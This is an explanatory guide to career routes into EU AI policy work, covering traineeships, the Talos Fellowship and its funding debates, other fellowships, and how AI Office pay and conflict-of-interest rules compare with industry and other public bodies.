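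An accredited assistant's job has no automatic next step. Assistants can't enter the Parliament's internal competitions, though the April 2026 resolution invited Parliament's leadership to explore letting them in. For now, those who want a permanent post have to sit an open competition. Moving to a political group is the more natural step for those who want to stay in politics, since group advisers can have open-ended contracts.

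Moving from an assistant's job to the AI Office can be difficult. The office's 2026 call required lawyers to have done hands-on compliance work, and drafting amendments does not clearly count. Its 2024 call for policy officers would have suited a former assistant much better.

Technology companies may be keener to hire someone who knows how the rules came about. Under the Staff Regulations, staff, including assistants, must inform the Parliament before taking a new job within two years of leaving. The Parliament can forbid the move or attach conditions if the job relates to their work in their last three years of service and could conflict with the Parliament's interests.

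### The Schuman traineeship

The Parliament's equivalent of the Blue Book traineeship takes about 500 trainees twice a year, according to the European Parliament's *Schuman traineeship* (2026). They stay for five months. Since January 2026, the grant in Brussels and Luxembourg has been €1,889 a month, according to the European Parliament's *Positive action scheme for trainees with disabilities*. This is about €350 more than the Blue Book grant. From 2027, the Parliament plans to give trainees in Luxembourg up to €500 a month extra towards housing.

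According to Eurodesk, an information service for young people, candidates must be at least 18 and have a university degree, although a limited number of places are open to people with vocational qualifications. They need a thorough knowledge of one EU language and a very good knowledge of another. Anyone who has worked in an EU institution or body for more than two consecutive months is ineligible, which rules out former Blue Book trainees.

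Applications for the Parliament's March to July 2027 traineeship session are open from 1 to 31 October 2026. Candidates can apply for up to three offers, according to the European Parliament's *Frequently asked questions*, so they know from the start what work they are applying for, unlike Blue Book candidates. Someone interested in AI could look for an offer in the research service or with a committee that handles digital policy. The Parliament's notices do not include the number of applicants, so the success rate cannot be compared with the Blue Book's 5.5%.

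Members also take their own trainees, either in the Parliament or in their home country. These trainees do research, prepare files and help the accredited assistants when asked, according to the European Parliament (2025). For someone who wants to become an assistant, this is probably better preparation than a Schuman traineeship, because the member who might hire them sees their work every day.

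## Fellowships that prepare people for EU AI policy work

A fellowship usually places people in a think tank that tries to influence EU institutions, rather than inside an institution as a traineeship or assistant's job does. It offers training, contacts and often a few months of paid work, but no EU body has to hire its graduates. A fellow who wants a contract post in the AI Office must go through the same selection as other applicants. The best-known programme for AI policy in Brussels is the Talos Fellowship, which accepted about 2% of applicants in spring 2025.

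### How Talos began

Training for Good, a small non-profit, launched the programme in 2022 as the EU Tech Policy Fellowship. According to Training for Good's *Announcing the EU Tech Policy Fellowship* (2022), the fellowship was open only to EU citizens and lasted about five months. Fellows joined a part-time online study group for six weeks and spent a week in Brussels. Some then worked for about three months at a host organisation, such as the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. The others got a month of help applying to the Commission, political parties and similar employers, including interview training. Most stipends were to be between €1,250 and €1,750 a month.

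About 30 people had taken part in the fellowship by the end of 2023, when Training for Good (2023) was preparing to turn it into a separate organisation with two cohorts a year. That organisation, now Talos Network, counted 130 alumni by 2026.

### Eight weeks online, a week in Brussels and a placement

The spring 2026 programme began with an eight-week online course from late January to mid-March. Fellows do weekly readings, hear guest speakers and write a policy brief for publication. The curriculum that Talos Network published with its call starts with forecasts of AI progress and the risks of advanced models. It then compares regulation in the EU, the United States and China, and covers the EU's other digital laws, industrial policy, national security and the economy. It does not list EPSO's tests or the Staff Regulations, so fellows have to prepare for official selections separately.

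The course can fit around other work. In *My Experience as a Talos Fellow*, Mason-Williams (2025) describes taking it alongside a doctorate in AI. The course is followed by a summit in Brussels, a week of talks and workshops where his cohort heard from people at the AI Office and DG CONNECT and practised pitching new policies. Such meetings can help fellows find the right unit and hear about unadvertised vacancies.

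The placement lasts four to six months. The Centre for Future Generations' *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows* (2025) introduces the think tank's three fellows. One joined the foresight team to develop AI scenarios, and another went into policy research and outreach. The third, who had a background in machine learning, was to research AI safety and EU policy. The think tank's researchers had criticised the Commission's search for a lead scientific adviser, so fellows there see the AI Office as an outside critic would.

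### Getting a place

Candidates for the spring 2026 cohort went through up to four stages:

1. They sent a CV and short essay answers, which Talos expected to take less than an hour.
2. Those on the shortlist did a test task of about 90 minutes and an automated interview of about 30.
3. They had a live interview with Talos staff, after which Talos made its final offers.
4. If necessary, they had an interview with a possible host.

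An offer from Talos does not guarantee a placement. If no host accepts a fellow, they move to the training track, which consists of the course and the summit. It is therefore risky to resign from a job before a host has confirmed the placement.

Applications rose from 32 in 2022 to nearly 1,000 for spring 2025, according to Talos Network (2024). Mason-Williams was one of 20 people selected for that cohort, an acceptance rate of about 2%. He remembers "thousands of applicants", which would make the rate lower. Even at 2%, a place was harder to get than a Blue Book traineeship, which accepts about 5.5% of applicants, though the fellowship's short application form probably attracts many people who are only mildly interested.

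Talos no longer restricts the fellowship to EU citizens, but it strongly prefers them because many of the EU jobs it prepares people for require EU citizenship. In the spring 2025 round, it could not sponsor visas for placements, according to Opportunities for Youth (2024). A British citizen would not need a visa for a placement in London, where the Ada Lovelace Institute has hosted fellows, but such a placement would lead more naturally to a job in Britain than to one in the Commission.

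The spring 2026 call advertised a paid placement but didn't give the amount. In a fundraising appeal for its 2026 budget, Talos Network put the cost of a six-month junior placement at €20,000, or about €3,300 a month. Fellows may receive less, since that amount may also have to cover taxes and administration. Candidates should ask about net pay before they commit to living in Brussels.

### The programme for experienced professionals

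The same appeal announced a Policy Leaders Programme for people with at least ten years' experience. Talos argued that they could move straight into senior jobs but found it hard to change career. The terms had changed by the time applications opened. Opportunities for Youth's *Top Artificial Intelligence Safety, Governance, Security, and Policy Fellowships Open for Applications* (2026) lists two tracks:

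- The placement track requires at least eight years' experience and leads to a 12-month placement, paid at €5,000 a month in Brussels and adjusted for living costs elsewhere.
- The training track requires at least 12 years and is for people who want to bring AI governance into the job they already have.

The autumn 2026 programme combined a week in Brussels with six weeks of online training, which took about ten hours a week and could be done alongside a full-time job. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *AI Policy Leaders Programme* gives the next deadline as 6 December 2026.

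A ministry official with 12 years' experience risks little on the training track. The placement track is a bigger decision because it means leaving a job for a year of paid work, with no guaranteed post afterwards. A lawyer who has worked on compliance investigations could apply directly for an AI Office contract. The placement makes more sense for an experienced official or manager who knows policymaking but has never worked on AI.

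Talos acknowledged in its appeal that it had not tested whether senior fellows achieve more than junior ones. It has since called the first pilot "strong" in a 2026 job advertisement, which gave no results.

### What 58 out of 83 means

Talos reports that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025, or 70%, moved into roles "directly contributing to advanced AI policy and safety", but it gives no criteria for which roles count. In its 2026 advertisement, Talos changed the figure to "over 70%" and described the roles more narrowly, as ones that "directly shape AI safety policy". An engineer who tests models at a private research organisation would fit the older wording better than the newer one. Mason-Williams is also hard to classify, because after the fellowship he was still a doctoral student but had presented a paper on AI governance and was organising events for Talos alumni in London.

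The number of alumni working in EU institutions is unknown. Talos lists the Commission, particularly the AI Office, among their employers, along with the UK's AI Security Institute, the OECD, national parliaments and many think tanks. Some alumni have founded organisations, including the French AI safety centre CeSIA. The 58 could include two Commission staff or 20, so a candidate cannot use the 70% to estimate the chance of getting an EU job.

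It is also unclear whether the 83 include all alumni, because Talos mentions a network of more than 100 in the same appeal. The others may be a recent cohort that had not had time to find jobs, which would be reasonable to leave out. If there were 100 alumni and none of the other 17 had moved into a relevant role, the share would be 58%.

Even a complete count would not show how many people got these jobs because of the fellowship. Talos accepts a small fraction of its applicants, partly for qualities that employers look for, so many of those it accepts would probably have found work in AI policy anyway. If half of the 83 would have done so, the fellowship would account for about 16 of the 58 moves, while the published success rate would still be 70%.

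A better test would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. Training for Good announced an external evaluation in 2023 and expected to publish it in early 2024. Neither of the two later funding appeals cites its results, although favourable results would have strengthened the case for funding.

A commenter on the more recent appeal asked whether fellows do more to reduce catastrophic risk than the people who would otherwise have been hired. Talos had not included this question in its own list of uncertainties. Suppose the fellowship turns an economist into an AI policy researcher, and a think tank hires her instead of an equally good candidate. The fellowship has changed her career, but the think tank's work is no better than it would have been. The gain is much larger if the post would otherwise have stayed empty.

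There is some evidence that suitable candidates are scarce. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of groups working on advanced AI about their hiring needs (*Survey results*, 2025). The leaders said European citizens who understood AI were among the hardest people to recruit. This makes it more plausible that a fellowship adds people whom employers could not easily have found elsewhere, at least in organisations like those surveyed.

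80,000 Hours reported which programmes respondents to the same survey had mentioned as good ways to build skills, and Talos came second, after the courses run by BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation. Talos cites this as independent proof that it is the world's second most important source of AI policy talent, which overstates the result because the survey did not measure where employers' recruits came from. The answers are still a good sign for Talos, because the respondents hire people in this field, but they ran AI safety organisations and their opinions may differ from those of a head of unit in the Commission.

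Talos also points out that many hosts have taken fellows in every cohort since 2022, but it pays for the placements, which gives hosts a reason to return. A host later hiring a fellow with its own money is stronger evidence that it values the fellows. Talos says many placements have led to full-time jobs but doesn't say how many.

### Dependence on one American funder

Most of Talos's money has come from Coefficient Giving, a large American grant-maker that used to be called Open Philanthropy and that draws on the Good Ventures foundation. Its published grants to the fellowship and its organisers come to about $2.6 million:

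- $461,069 for two cohorts of the earlier fellowship and for running costs, according to Open Philanthropy's *Training for Good operating costs and EU Tech Policy Fellowship*
- $662,378 to Talos, according to Open Philanthropy's *Talos Network general support*
- $1,493,840 to Talos in two further grants, according to Good Ventures

This dependence has already put the programme at risk. In late 2024 Talos had enough money to last only until January 2025 and warned that it might have to pause. A crowdfunding appeal on Manifund raised nothing (Conrad, *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*). Talos survived, and expected to raise about 80% of its €2.5 million budget for 2026 from previous donors. One new source is the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, which recommended a grant of $129,000 (Future of Life Institute, *Talos Network*, 2026).

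Talos quotes €20,000 as the cost of adding one more junior placement. It trains about 50 people a year in its main fellowship, so a budget of €2.5 million averages about €50,000 per fellow, though that budget also pays for other programmes. Talos quoted €50,000 for a 12-month senior placement, but the salary it later advertised would alone come to €60,000 over that period.

Talos thinks its reliance on a single donor is probably the biggest obstacle to new kinds of placement, especially in government. Public bodies may object to a fellow whose salary comes entirely from one American foundation, or their rules may forbid it. Talos therefore appealed to other donors for €200,000 to fund placements in European government institutions. It said it was still testing whether these institutions cared where the money came from, and that it did not know whether government placements achieve more than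 think tank ones.

More European donors could make such placements politically easier, but they would not remove the legal difficulty at the Commission, which normally accepts seconded experts only from public employers. Someone on a Talos salary would still need an exception. National ministries have their own rules, and some may be more flexible.

### Should private donors help to train regulators?

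This kind of funding caused a public dispute in the United States in 2023. Politico reported, in an article summarised by Fortune (2023), that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics feared that the fellows would turn Congress's attention towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrict AI companies sooner. Other critics, quoted in VentureBeat's *AI and policy leaders debate web of effective altruism in AI security*, thought concern about existential risk was crowding out work on bias, misinformation and ordinary cybersecurity.

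Many of the fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains people with technical knowledge and places them in government for one or two years. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, called this a conflict of interest because fellows could work on laws that mattered to their funders. Horizon replied that it did not pursue particular policies or screen candidates for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* gives supporters' practical argument that policymakers struggle to keep up with new technology and need people who understand it. It also notes that Open Philanthropy had been an early backer of OpenAI.

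The argument has since reached Brussels. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit had links to effective altruism. He said that their focus on catastrophe was gaining influence over a rival tradition centred on human rights, and that this could affect how the AI Act is enforced.

Stretton's objection applies only weakly to Talos alumni in the AI Office. The American fellows were paid with a donor's money while they worked in government. A former Talos fellow at the Commission has passed an official selection process, receives a public salary and is subject to the EU's conflict-of-interest rules. The donor can't end the fellow's contract or choose their cases.

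Talos has a harder time answering the concern about ideas, because it cannot give Horizon's reply. In its 2026 advertisement, Talos says it looks for "mission-aligned people who take frontier AI risk seriously". In 2022, Training for Good said even more explicitly that the programme was meant to give effective altruists a head start in European AI policy. If the AI Office recruits several people from such a programme, they will already agree about which dangers matter most.

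In the AI Safety unit, that agreement partly reflects the job, since people who have studied systemic risks are natural candidates to supervise how companies handle them. But staff with similar training may overlook other harms the Act covers. The AI Office could reduce this risk by recruiting specialists in discrimination or consumer protection to the same case teams, without turning away former fellows.

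There may be fewer training programmes for people from that other tradition. Aspiration's *Policy Leadership Initiative* describes a scheme that grew out of its founder's work on digital policy in Brussels and concern that the people most harmed by technology were seldom present when decisions were made. The scheme is closing after nearly four years.

The Future of Life Institute raises a more specific issue because it funds Talos, is listed as a placement host and lobbies on AI. According to NEWS.am, it opened its Brussels office in mid-2021, as discussions of the AI Act were beginning. A fellow placed there could later join the AI Office and enforce rules that the institute had tried to shape. Talos could make such links easier to judge by publishing how many alumni work in each EU institution and where they did their placements.

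### Other fellowships

Few other programmes combine AI policy with a placement in Brussels. Three that offered places in 2026 overlap with Talos in part.

| Programme | Who it suits | Length and place | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI Summer Fellowship, applied track | People with skills for non-research jobs in AI governance | Three months in London | £12,000, plus travel support |
| Connecting Europe Fellowship, European Policy Centre | Researchers and professionals from countries seeking EU membership, with at least a year's experience | Three months in Brussels | A mobility grant, not a salary |
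| EU Food Transition Fellowship, School for Moral Ambition | Professionals, typically with at least five years' experience | Seven months, with placements in Brussels and Berlin | A salary |

GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, is the closest to Talos in subject. The terms in the table come from GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*. Applications for the next round closed on 12 July 2026, according to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*. The Applied Track suits someone who wants to move into communications, operations or policy work in the field, but someone who wants to get to know the EU institutions would learn more in Brussels.

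The Connecting Europe Fellowship covers digital governance and several other subjects, according to Eurodesk. The European Policy Centre specifies that applicants need their employer's support, so the fellowship is not for someone between jobs. A Serbian think tank researcher could use it to make contacts in Brussels without the EU citizenship that a staff post requires.

The third programme does not cover AI. The European's *Europe's biggest policy fights need more than politicians* describes a month of training and a six-month placement with an organisation involved in EU policy disputes over food and farming. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, also recommended €400,000 for the school's fellowship on alternative proteins, according to Longterm Wiki's *The School for Moral Ambition*. Someone set on AI governance would do better to apply to Talos again than to spend seven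 months on agriculture.

### Combining a fellowship with the official routes

A fellowship with a think-tank placement does not count towards the time limits on EU jobs, so a graduate can do Talos first and a Blue Book traineeship afterwards. On the 2026 timetable, a spring fellow could have applied for the traineeship in February, during the online course, and started it in October, after a five-month placement. The reverse order also works, and may suit a trainee who has to leave the Commission at the end of the five-month traineeship.

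The placement counts for less in some official selections than its reputation in the field might suggest. It seldom provides the experience of compliance work that AI Office lawyers need, and its six months add little to an application in the open competition for AI specialists.

A fellowship can help more with applications for the AI Office's technology profile. A machine-learning graduate who wrote about model evaluations during a placement can list that work on the application form. A political scientist gains knowledge and contacts from the same placement but still has no obvious profile to apply for.

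People can also learn the subject without the fellowship. Several respondents to the 80,000 Hours survey thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give candidates who were talented or already had one to three years of relevant experience enough background in AI for jobs outside technical research. Someone with a secure policy job could take a course, publish some work on the AI Act and then apply for an EU post without giving up a salary.

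## Pay compared with AI companies and other public bodies

An AI specialist with five years' experience who moves to Brussels for a contract post in the AI Office takes home about €4,700 a month. That compares well with a fellowship or an academic job but is a small fraction of what leading AI companies pay their technical staff. It is also about a sixth less than a new official takes home at AD 5, the entry grade for graduates. Recruits may also have to sell shares before they start and tell the Commission about their next job when they leave.

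### How EU pay is built

Basic salary depends on a person's grade and, within the grade, on a step that normally rises every two years. The Official Journal of the European Union's *2025 Annual Update of the Remuneration and Pensions* (2025) sets the scale that took effect on 1 July 2025. An official at AD 5 starts on €6,152.64 a month.

Other figures for the same grade circulate because the scale changes at least once a year. For example, the European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025) gives the April 2025 rate of €5,973.44. According to Union Syndicale's *2025 Annual update* (2025), the yearly update keeps EU salaries in line with those of national civil servants in a sample of ten member states. The market for AI researchers does not affect the update. Union Syndicale (2026) expected the next update, effective July 2026, to exceed 3%. At exactly 3%, the AD 5 starting salary would rise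 to about €6,337.

Most newcomers from abroad also receive an expatriation allowance of 16% of basic salary. Foreigners who have lived and worked in Belgium for many years normally get a foreign-residence allowance of 4% instead, so a German who has spent the last six years at a Brussels think tank gets a much smaller allowance than one who arrives from Berlin. EU Jobs Aggregator's *How EU Salaries Work* lists both rates, but the 10.1% pension contribution it gives is long out of date.

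Parents receive considerably more than single people. The household allowance is €241 a month plus 2% of basic salary, and each dependent child adds €527, plus an education allowance of up to €358. The expatriation allowance is calculated on salary plus the household and child allowances, so a contract agent on €5,034 with a spouse and two children would receive about €1,600 a month more than a single colleague, before any education allowance. The institution deducts any family benefits the household receives from a national system.

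EU staff pay no national income tax on their salary. Instead, they pay an EU tax at rates from 8% to 45% and a 6% solidarity levy, both on only part of the salary. They also contribute to a pension and to health, accident and unemployment insurance. The pension contribution rose from 13.1% to 14.1% of basic salary in July 2026, according to Union Syndicale.

### The starting grade of a contract agent

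An FG IV contract agent's starting grade depends on how long they have worked or studied since the degree that qualified them for the post. The *Decision of the Steering Committee* (2017) of EACEA, the agency that manages EU education and culture funding, reproduces the Commission's rules.

| Experience after the qualifying degree | Grade | Basic monthly salary |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 years | 13 | €4,449 |
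| 5 to 17 years | 14 | €5,034 |
| 17 years or more | 16 | €6,445 |

The Commission counts experience more generously here than EPSO does in the AI competition. Any paid work or paid traineeship counts, whether or not it involved AI. Further degrees also count, up to a maximum of three years for a doctorate. Someone with a three-year bachelor's degree, a two-year master's and a three-year doctorate therefore has five years of credit and can start in grade 14 without any work experience.

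The Commission sets a person's grade on their start date. A candidate who is a month or two short of five years of experience may do better to ask for a later date, because grade 14 pays €585 a month more than grade 13. An agent who starts in grade 13 has the grade reviewed when the contract is renewed, but only after at least three years of service. By then, the lower grade would have cost the agent about €21,000 before tax.

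Agents who start in grade 14 don't get this review, and the yearly exercise that moves some contract agents up a grade covers only those hired under Article 3a. An AI Office specialist, hired under Article 3b, can therefore expect little pay progression beyond a step every two years. On the present scale, these steps would raise the basic salary about 4% by the fifth year, from €5,034 to €5,246.

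### From gross to net

Take a single Dutch machine-learning engineer with five years' experience who moves from Amsterdam to join the AI Office as a technology specialist. AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority in Frankfurt, publishes net salaries for this grade. Its figures include a 2.7% supplement for the cost of living in Frankfurt and the old pension rate. Without the supplement and with the new rate, the engineer's monthly pay in Brussels looks like this:

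| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Basic salary, FG IV grade 14 | €5,034 |
| Pension contribution (14.1%) | −€710 |
| Health, accident and unemployment insurance (2.61%) | −€131 |
| EU tax and solidarity levy | about −€290 |
| Net salary before allowances | about €3,900 |
| Expatriation allowance (16%) | +€805 |
| Take-home pay | about €4,700 |

The expatriation allowance is tax-free and offsets most of the deductions. A Belgian colleague in the same job doesn't receive it and takes home about €3,900.

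The Dutch engineer takes home a little over €56,000 a year. A private employer in Belgium would have to offer a gross salary of about €103,000 to match that if tax and social contributions took 45%, which is plausible for a single person on good pay there.

Pay for the same grade varies between EU bodies because the EU adjusts it for local living costs. The adjustment index is 100 for Brussels and Luxembourg, which are the reference point. It is 87 for ENISA's staff in Athens and the Joint Research Centre's staff near Varese in Italy, and 106.7 for the Fundamental Rights Agency's staff in Vienna. The engineer would take home about €4,100 in Athens and €5,000 in Vienna.

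### Contract agents and officials in the same team

Officials earn more than contract agents at every career stage. The table compares the pay of single people who have moved to Brussels and start on the first step. AMLA doesn't give a net figure for AD 8, so the one here is an estimate extrapolated from its figures for AD 5 to AD 7.

| Position | Basic monthly salary | Expatriation allowance | Take-home pay |
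|---|---|---|---|
| Contract agent, FG IV grade 14 | €5,034 | €805 | about €4,700 |
| Official, AD 5 | €6,153 | €984 | about €5,670 |
| Official, AD 8 | €8,911 | €1,426 | about €7,900 |

An official straight from university can take home almost €1,000 a month more than a contract agent with five years' experience. Even a contract agent with 17 years' experience, in grade 16, earns only €292 more in basic salary than a new graduate at AD 5.

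The comparison with AD 8 matters most for AI specialists because the 2026 AI competition was for that grade. A model evaluator with just enough experience to enter the competition would start in grade 14 in a contract post. An AD 8 official could be running the same evaluations but would earn €3,877 more a month in basic salary.

Contract agents earn less partly because they work under supervision and so have less responsibility. That doesn't explain why a specialist earns less than a newly recruited graduate who supervises nobody. A better explanation is that the EU introduced contract agents in 2004 as a cheaper category of staff for supporting tasks, and the AI Office now uses that category for some of its most specialised work.

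Seconded national experts may be among the best-paid people in a team. Those who receive the daily allowance get more from it than the Dutch engineer's entire take-home pay, on top of their home salary. A civil servant who can choose between the two routes will usually earn more on secondment.

### Room to pay more

Under the Commission's rules for contract agents, a department can ask for a recruit to start in a higher grade than their experience would give them, according to EACEA. The department must justify the request, and the rules accept "labour market conditions for the profile in question" as one reason. The shortage of people who can test frontier models seems to be a clear example.

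FG IV goes up to grade 18, which starts at €8,250 a month. If the AI Office could place a specialist at that grade, it would close most of the pay gap with an official at AD 8. The European Commission did not mention this in its 2026 call for AI Office staff, and only the department can request it. A candidate with another offer should therefore raise it before signing.

Hiring at higher grades would also mean fewer recruits. The basic salaries of 40 specialists in grade 14 come to about €201,000 a month, which would pay for only 24 in grade 18. If the office is short of people who can do the most difficult evaluations, 24 experts might achieve more than 40 people with average skills. But much of its work is monitoring providers, reading documents and preparing cases, which requires a larger staff.

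The European Commission (2013) set a stricter rule for temporary agents who fill a vacancy without having passed a competition, capping their starting grade at AD 8 unless they are managers. Senior posts with their own procedure can pay much more. The lead scientific adviser's grade, AD 13, now starts at about €198,000 a year.

However they applied these rules, the EU institutions could not match the highest offers from industry. The top of the pay scale for officials is €25,986 a month, or about €312,000 a year, and few people ever reach it.

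### What AI companies pay

In 2025 Transformer reported that recent AI Office vacancies paid between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, while technical workers at top AI companies could easily earn seven-figure packages. A few packages were worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The top of the AI Office's range was between the AD 7 and AD 8 salaries at the time. Technologists on contracts were nearer the bottom, with a basic salary of around $69,000 in grade 14.

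A package of $1 million was worth about €845,000 at the exchange rate Transformer used, or 14 times the Dutch engineer's basic salary. Tax reduces the difference, because the company's employee pays national income tax and the engineer does not. If half of the package went to tax, about €423,000 would remain, or seven and a half times the engineer's take-home pay.

Much of such a package may be shares, and shares in a private company can be hard to sell and may lose value. If shares made up 60% of the $1 million and became worthless, the remaining cash would still come to about €169,000 after tax at the same rate, three times the engineer's pay.

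These figures are for technical staff at the most successful companies, many of which are in San Francisco or London. Most applicants to the AI Office don't have a job offer at that level. The figures are also a poor guide to what a lawyer or policy researcher could earn, because companies compete less fiercely for those skills.

### What other public bodies pay

The UK's AI Security Institute competes directly with the AI Office for people who evaluate models. András Baneth, the EU staffing consultant, told Transformer that rigid pay scales left the EU little flexibility to attract people from the private sector, while the British institute could pay more than typical civil service jobs. The institute has advertised technical posts with a civil service base salary plus a technical allowance, so it can pay specialists more without changing the scale for everyone else.

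The institute also had more money to spend. It started with £100 million (about $135 million), according to figures from the Centre for Future Generations that Transformer cites, while the AI Office had €46.5 million (about $55 million). Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, compared it to a start-up within government and said it moved quickly because its set-up freed it from much of the government's bureaucracy.

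British pay was higher for only some jobs. According to a 2024 Reuters report carried by Fox News, the institute offered up to about $171,000 for its most senior posts, such as head of engineering, but no more than £47,000 (just under $60,000) for a job overseeing work on the societal impacts of AI. EU bodies, including the AI Office, were offering about $65,000 at the time, with lower tax. The institute seems to have spent its money on a few people it particularly wanted, so a social scientist might have been better off in Brussels.

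The same report also described an American plan to recruit 50 experts to an "AI Corps" in the Department of Homeland Security, which advertised a salary of $143,000 for an IT specialist in AI.

The British government continues to offer high salaries for senior AI jobs. Dunton's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director* describes a post whose holder will help the civil service attract "frontier AI capability", partly through new pay arrangements. The maximum salary is about €187,000 at €1.15 to the pound, whereas a director in the Commission starts on about €224,000, at AD 14. The EU's pay problem therefore seems to affect its senior managers less than the specialists several levels below them.

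### Think tanks and fellowships

EU pay compares much better with pay at the non-profits where many governance researchers work. Talos pays its senior fellows in Brussels €5,000 a month, almost exactly the basic salary of a grade 14 contract agent. If the Talos figure is before tax, and tax and social contributions take 40% of it, a fellow keeps €3,000 a month, while a contract agent who has moved from abroad keeps €4,700.

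A junior Talos placement costs about €3,300 a month, and the fellow may receive less. A junior researcher who qualifies for FG IV would start in grade 13 on a basic salary of €4,449 a month, so could expect a clear rise in income. Talos placements are fellowships, however, and a senior researcher at a well-funded think tank may earn considerably more.

### Does low pay keep people away?

The best-known criticism of the AI Office's pay comes from Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the Parliament who played a key role in the AI Act. He told Transformer that the office's salaries would be considered good in any member state and in almost any other sector, but that "they don't compete" with what people with AI expertise can earn. If he is right, the office can lose the few people whose skills it needs most.

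After Italy's data protection authority temporarily shut down ChatGPT in 2023, it tried to hire four AI experts, but about a dozen candidates dropped out over issues including pay, according to Fox News. "So far we have lost," said Guido Scorza, a member of the authority's board. The authority did not say how many would have stayed for more money, so it is unclear how much pay mattered.

In the same report, Hogarth gave the usual reply that the technical experts who had joined the British institute from companies such as Google DeepMind and OpenAI were "seeking more than a high salary" and wanted to help make AI models safe. Some people accept large pay cuts for this reason, and the AI Office has attracted a few of them, including Simon Möller from Google. But Hogarth's institute says it compares its salaries with those in industry, so his recruits may have accepted less than a company would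 pay while still needing more than the EU's contract scale offers.

The people who join the AI Office are also a misleading sample for judging whether its pay deters candidates, because they all found the salary high enough to accept. Nobody has published a survey of those who turned the office down, but the Commission's 2025 report on contract staff listed pay among the reasons for the uneven mix of nationalities.

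The coefficients that the EU uses to adjust pay for living costs put prices in Copenhagen and Dublin about 30% above those in Brussels, and prices in Warsaw about 18% below. The engineer's €4,700 in Brussels buys roughly what €6,100 would buy in Copenhagen, or €3,900 in Warsaw. The offer is therefore worth more to a Dane than a direct comparison with salaries at home suggests, and less to a Pole, who would spend part of any rise in pay on higher rent.

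The criticism that pay is too low doesn't apply to many lawyers and policy staff. Someone from a ministry in a lower-paying country, a university or a small non-profit will often earn more at the AI Office than before, though a partner in a commercial law firm won't. Pay is most likely to deter experienced model evaluators and security researchers, who have the best alternatives and are the hardest for the office to replace.

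The office could help this group most by using the higher starting grades its rules already allow. An extra €3,000 a month could persuade someone who is choosing between Brussels and the British institute, or who wants the job but has a family to support. It wouldn't tempt a researcher with a million-dollar offer.

### Shares and other interests

AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, which can create a conflict of interest if a former employee wants to join the companies' regulator. The AI Office's 2026 call says only that its posts are "subject to rules on conflicts of interest". The main rules are in the Staff Regulations and apply to contract and temporary agents as well as officials.

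Article 11 requires the institution to check, before recruiting a candidate, whether they have a personal interest that could impair their independence. Candidates must declare such interests on a form. After they join, Article 11a forbids them to handle a matter in which they have a family or financial interest of this kind. It also bars staff from keeping or buying an interest in a company under the institution's authority if its "kind or magnitude" might impair their independence.

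The text sets no threshold in euros, so the institution has to judge each case. A pension fund with small holdings in every large technology company is unlikely to matter, but shares worth €200,000 in a model developer that the AI Office supervises almost certainly would. The owner could offer to sell them, but employees of private companies can often sell only when the company allows it, and may have to sell at a bad time.

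A specialist in a large department might be able to keep the shares and stay away from that company's cases. This would work less well in the AI Safety unit, because only a few companies build the most capable models, and a specialist who couldn't work on one of them would miss a large part of the job. Before resigning, someone leaving an AI company should therefore ask the AI Office what it would require, especially if they would also lose unvested shares.

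A partner's job can raise the same question. Under Article 13, staff must tell the institution if their spouse has a paid job. If that job is incompatible with their own, the institution decides whether they can stay in their post or must move to another. This could easily come up in AI safety, a small field where one partner may work for a regulator and the other for a developer.

Researchers also lose some freedom to publish. They must inform the institution before publishing anything about the EU's work, and it has 30 working days to object if the text could seriously harm the EU's interests. The institution probably wouldn't object to a paper on interpretability, but it might object to one that draws on the evaluation of a particular company's model.

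### Restrictions after leaving

Article 16 of the Staff Regulations requires AI Office staff, like parliamentary assistants, to report any new work, even unpaid, for two years after they leave. The institution may forbid the work or attach conditions if it relates to their last three years of service and conflicts with the institution's interests. If the institution does not reply within 30 working days, it is taken to have consented.

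If the Dutch engineer spends three years evaluating one developer's models and then receives an offer from that developer, the Commission could refuse the move, or allow it on condition that the engineer has no part in the company's dealings with the AI Office. A university post would need the same notification, but the Commission would probably not object. Its decision on a job with a rival developer is harder to predict, because the engineer may know confidential details about how the first company protects and tests its models. The duty not to disclose such information has no time limit.

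For 12 months after senior officials leave, the institution must also, in principle, forbid them to lobby their former colleagues on matters they were responsible for during their last three years in the job. This rule would not apply to an ordinary technology specialist.

The restrictions affect contract agents more than officials, who can avoid them by staying. A contract agent can stay in the AI Office for at most six years, and the companies that would most value the experience are the ones the Office supervises. Someone who plans to return to industry could ask to work on several providers, or on methods and benchmarks, so that a single case does not rule out a whole set of employers.

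Agents who can't find work after their contract ends may claim an EU unemployment allowance, which would be capped at €2,837 a month for the engineer. Departing agents also keep their pension contributions, which come to about €51,000 over six years on the starting salary. An EU pension normally requires ten years' service, so someone who leaves after six would usually transfer the value of their rights to another scheme.

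## Whether these routes have staffed the AI Office

The AI Office now has about as many staff as the Commission announced in 2024, but it reached that number more than a year later than planned. Only half work in the two units that enforce the AI Act. Staff figures in press reports range from 35 to more than 140, mostly because some cover one unit and others the whole office. A few also include people the Commission has yet to hire.

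### Headcounts from 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, the Law Society of Ireland reported that the AI Office would have more than 140 staff when it began work on 16 June. The Commission may have meant the office's eventual size, because the office was still far smaller six months later. Voss, a German MEP, estimated in *Getting serious about AI rules* (2024) that it had around 85 staff, only about 30 of whom worked specifically on the AI Act. He was campaigning for more staff and gave no source, but his estimate fits the official figure of more than 100 in mid-2025, from data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*.

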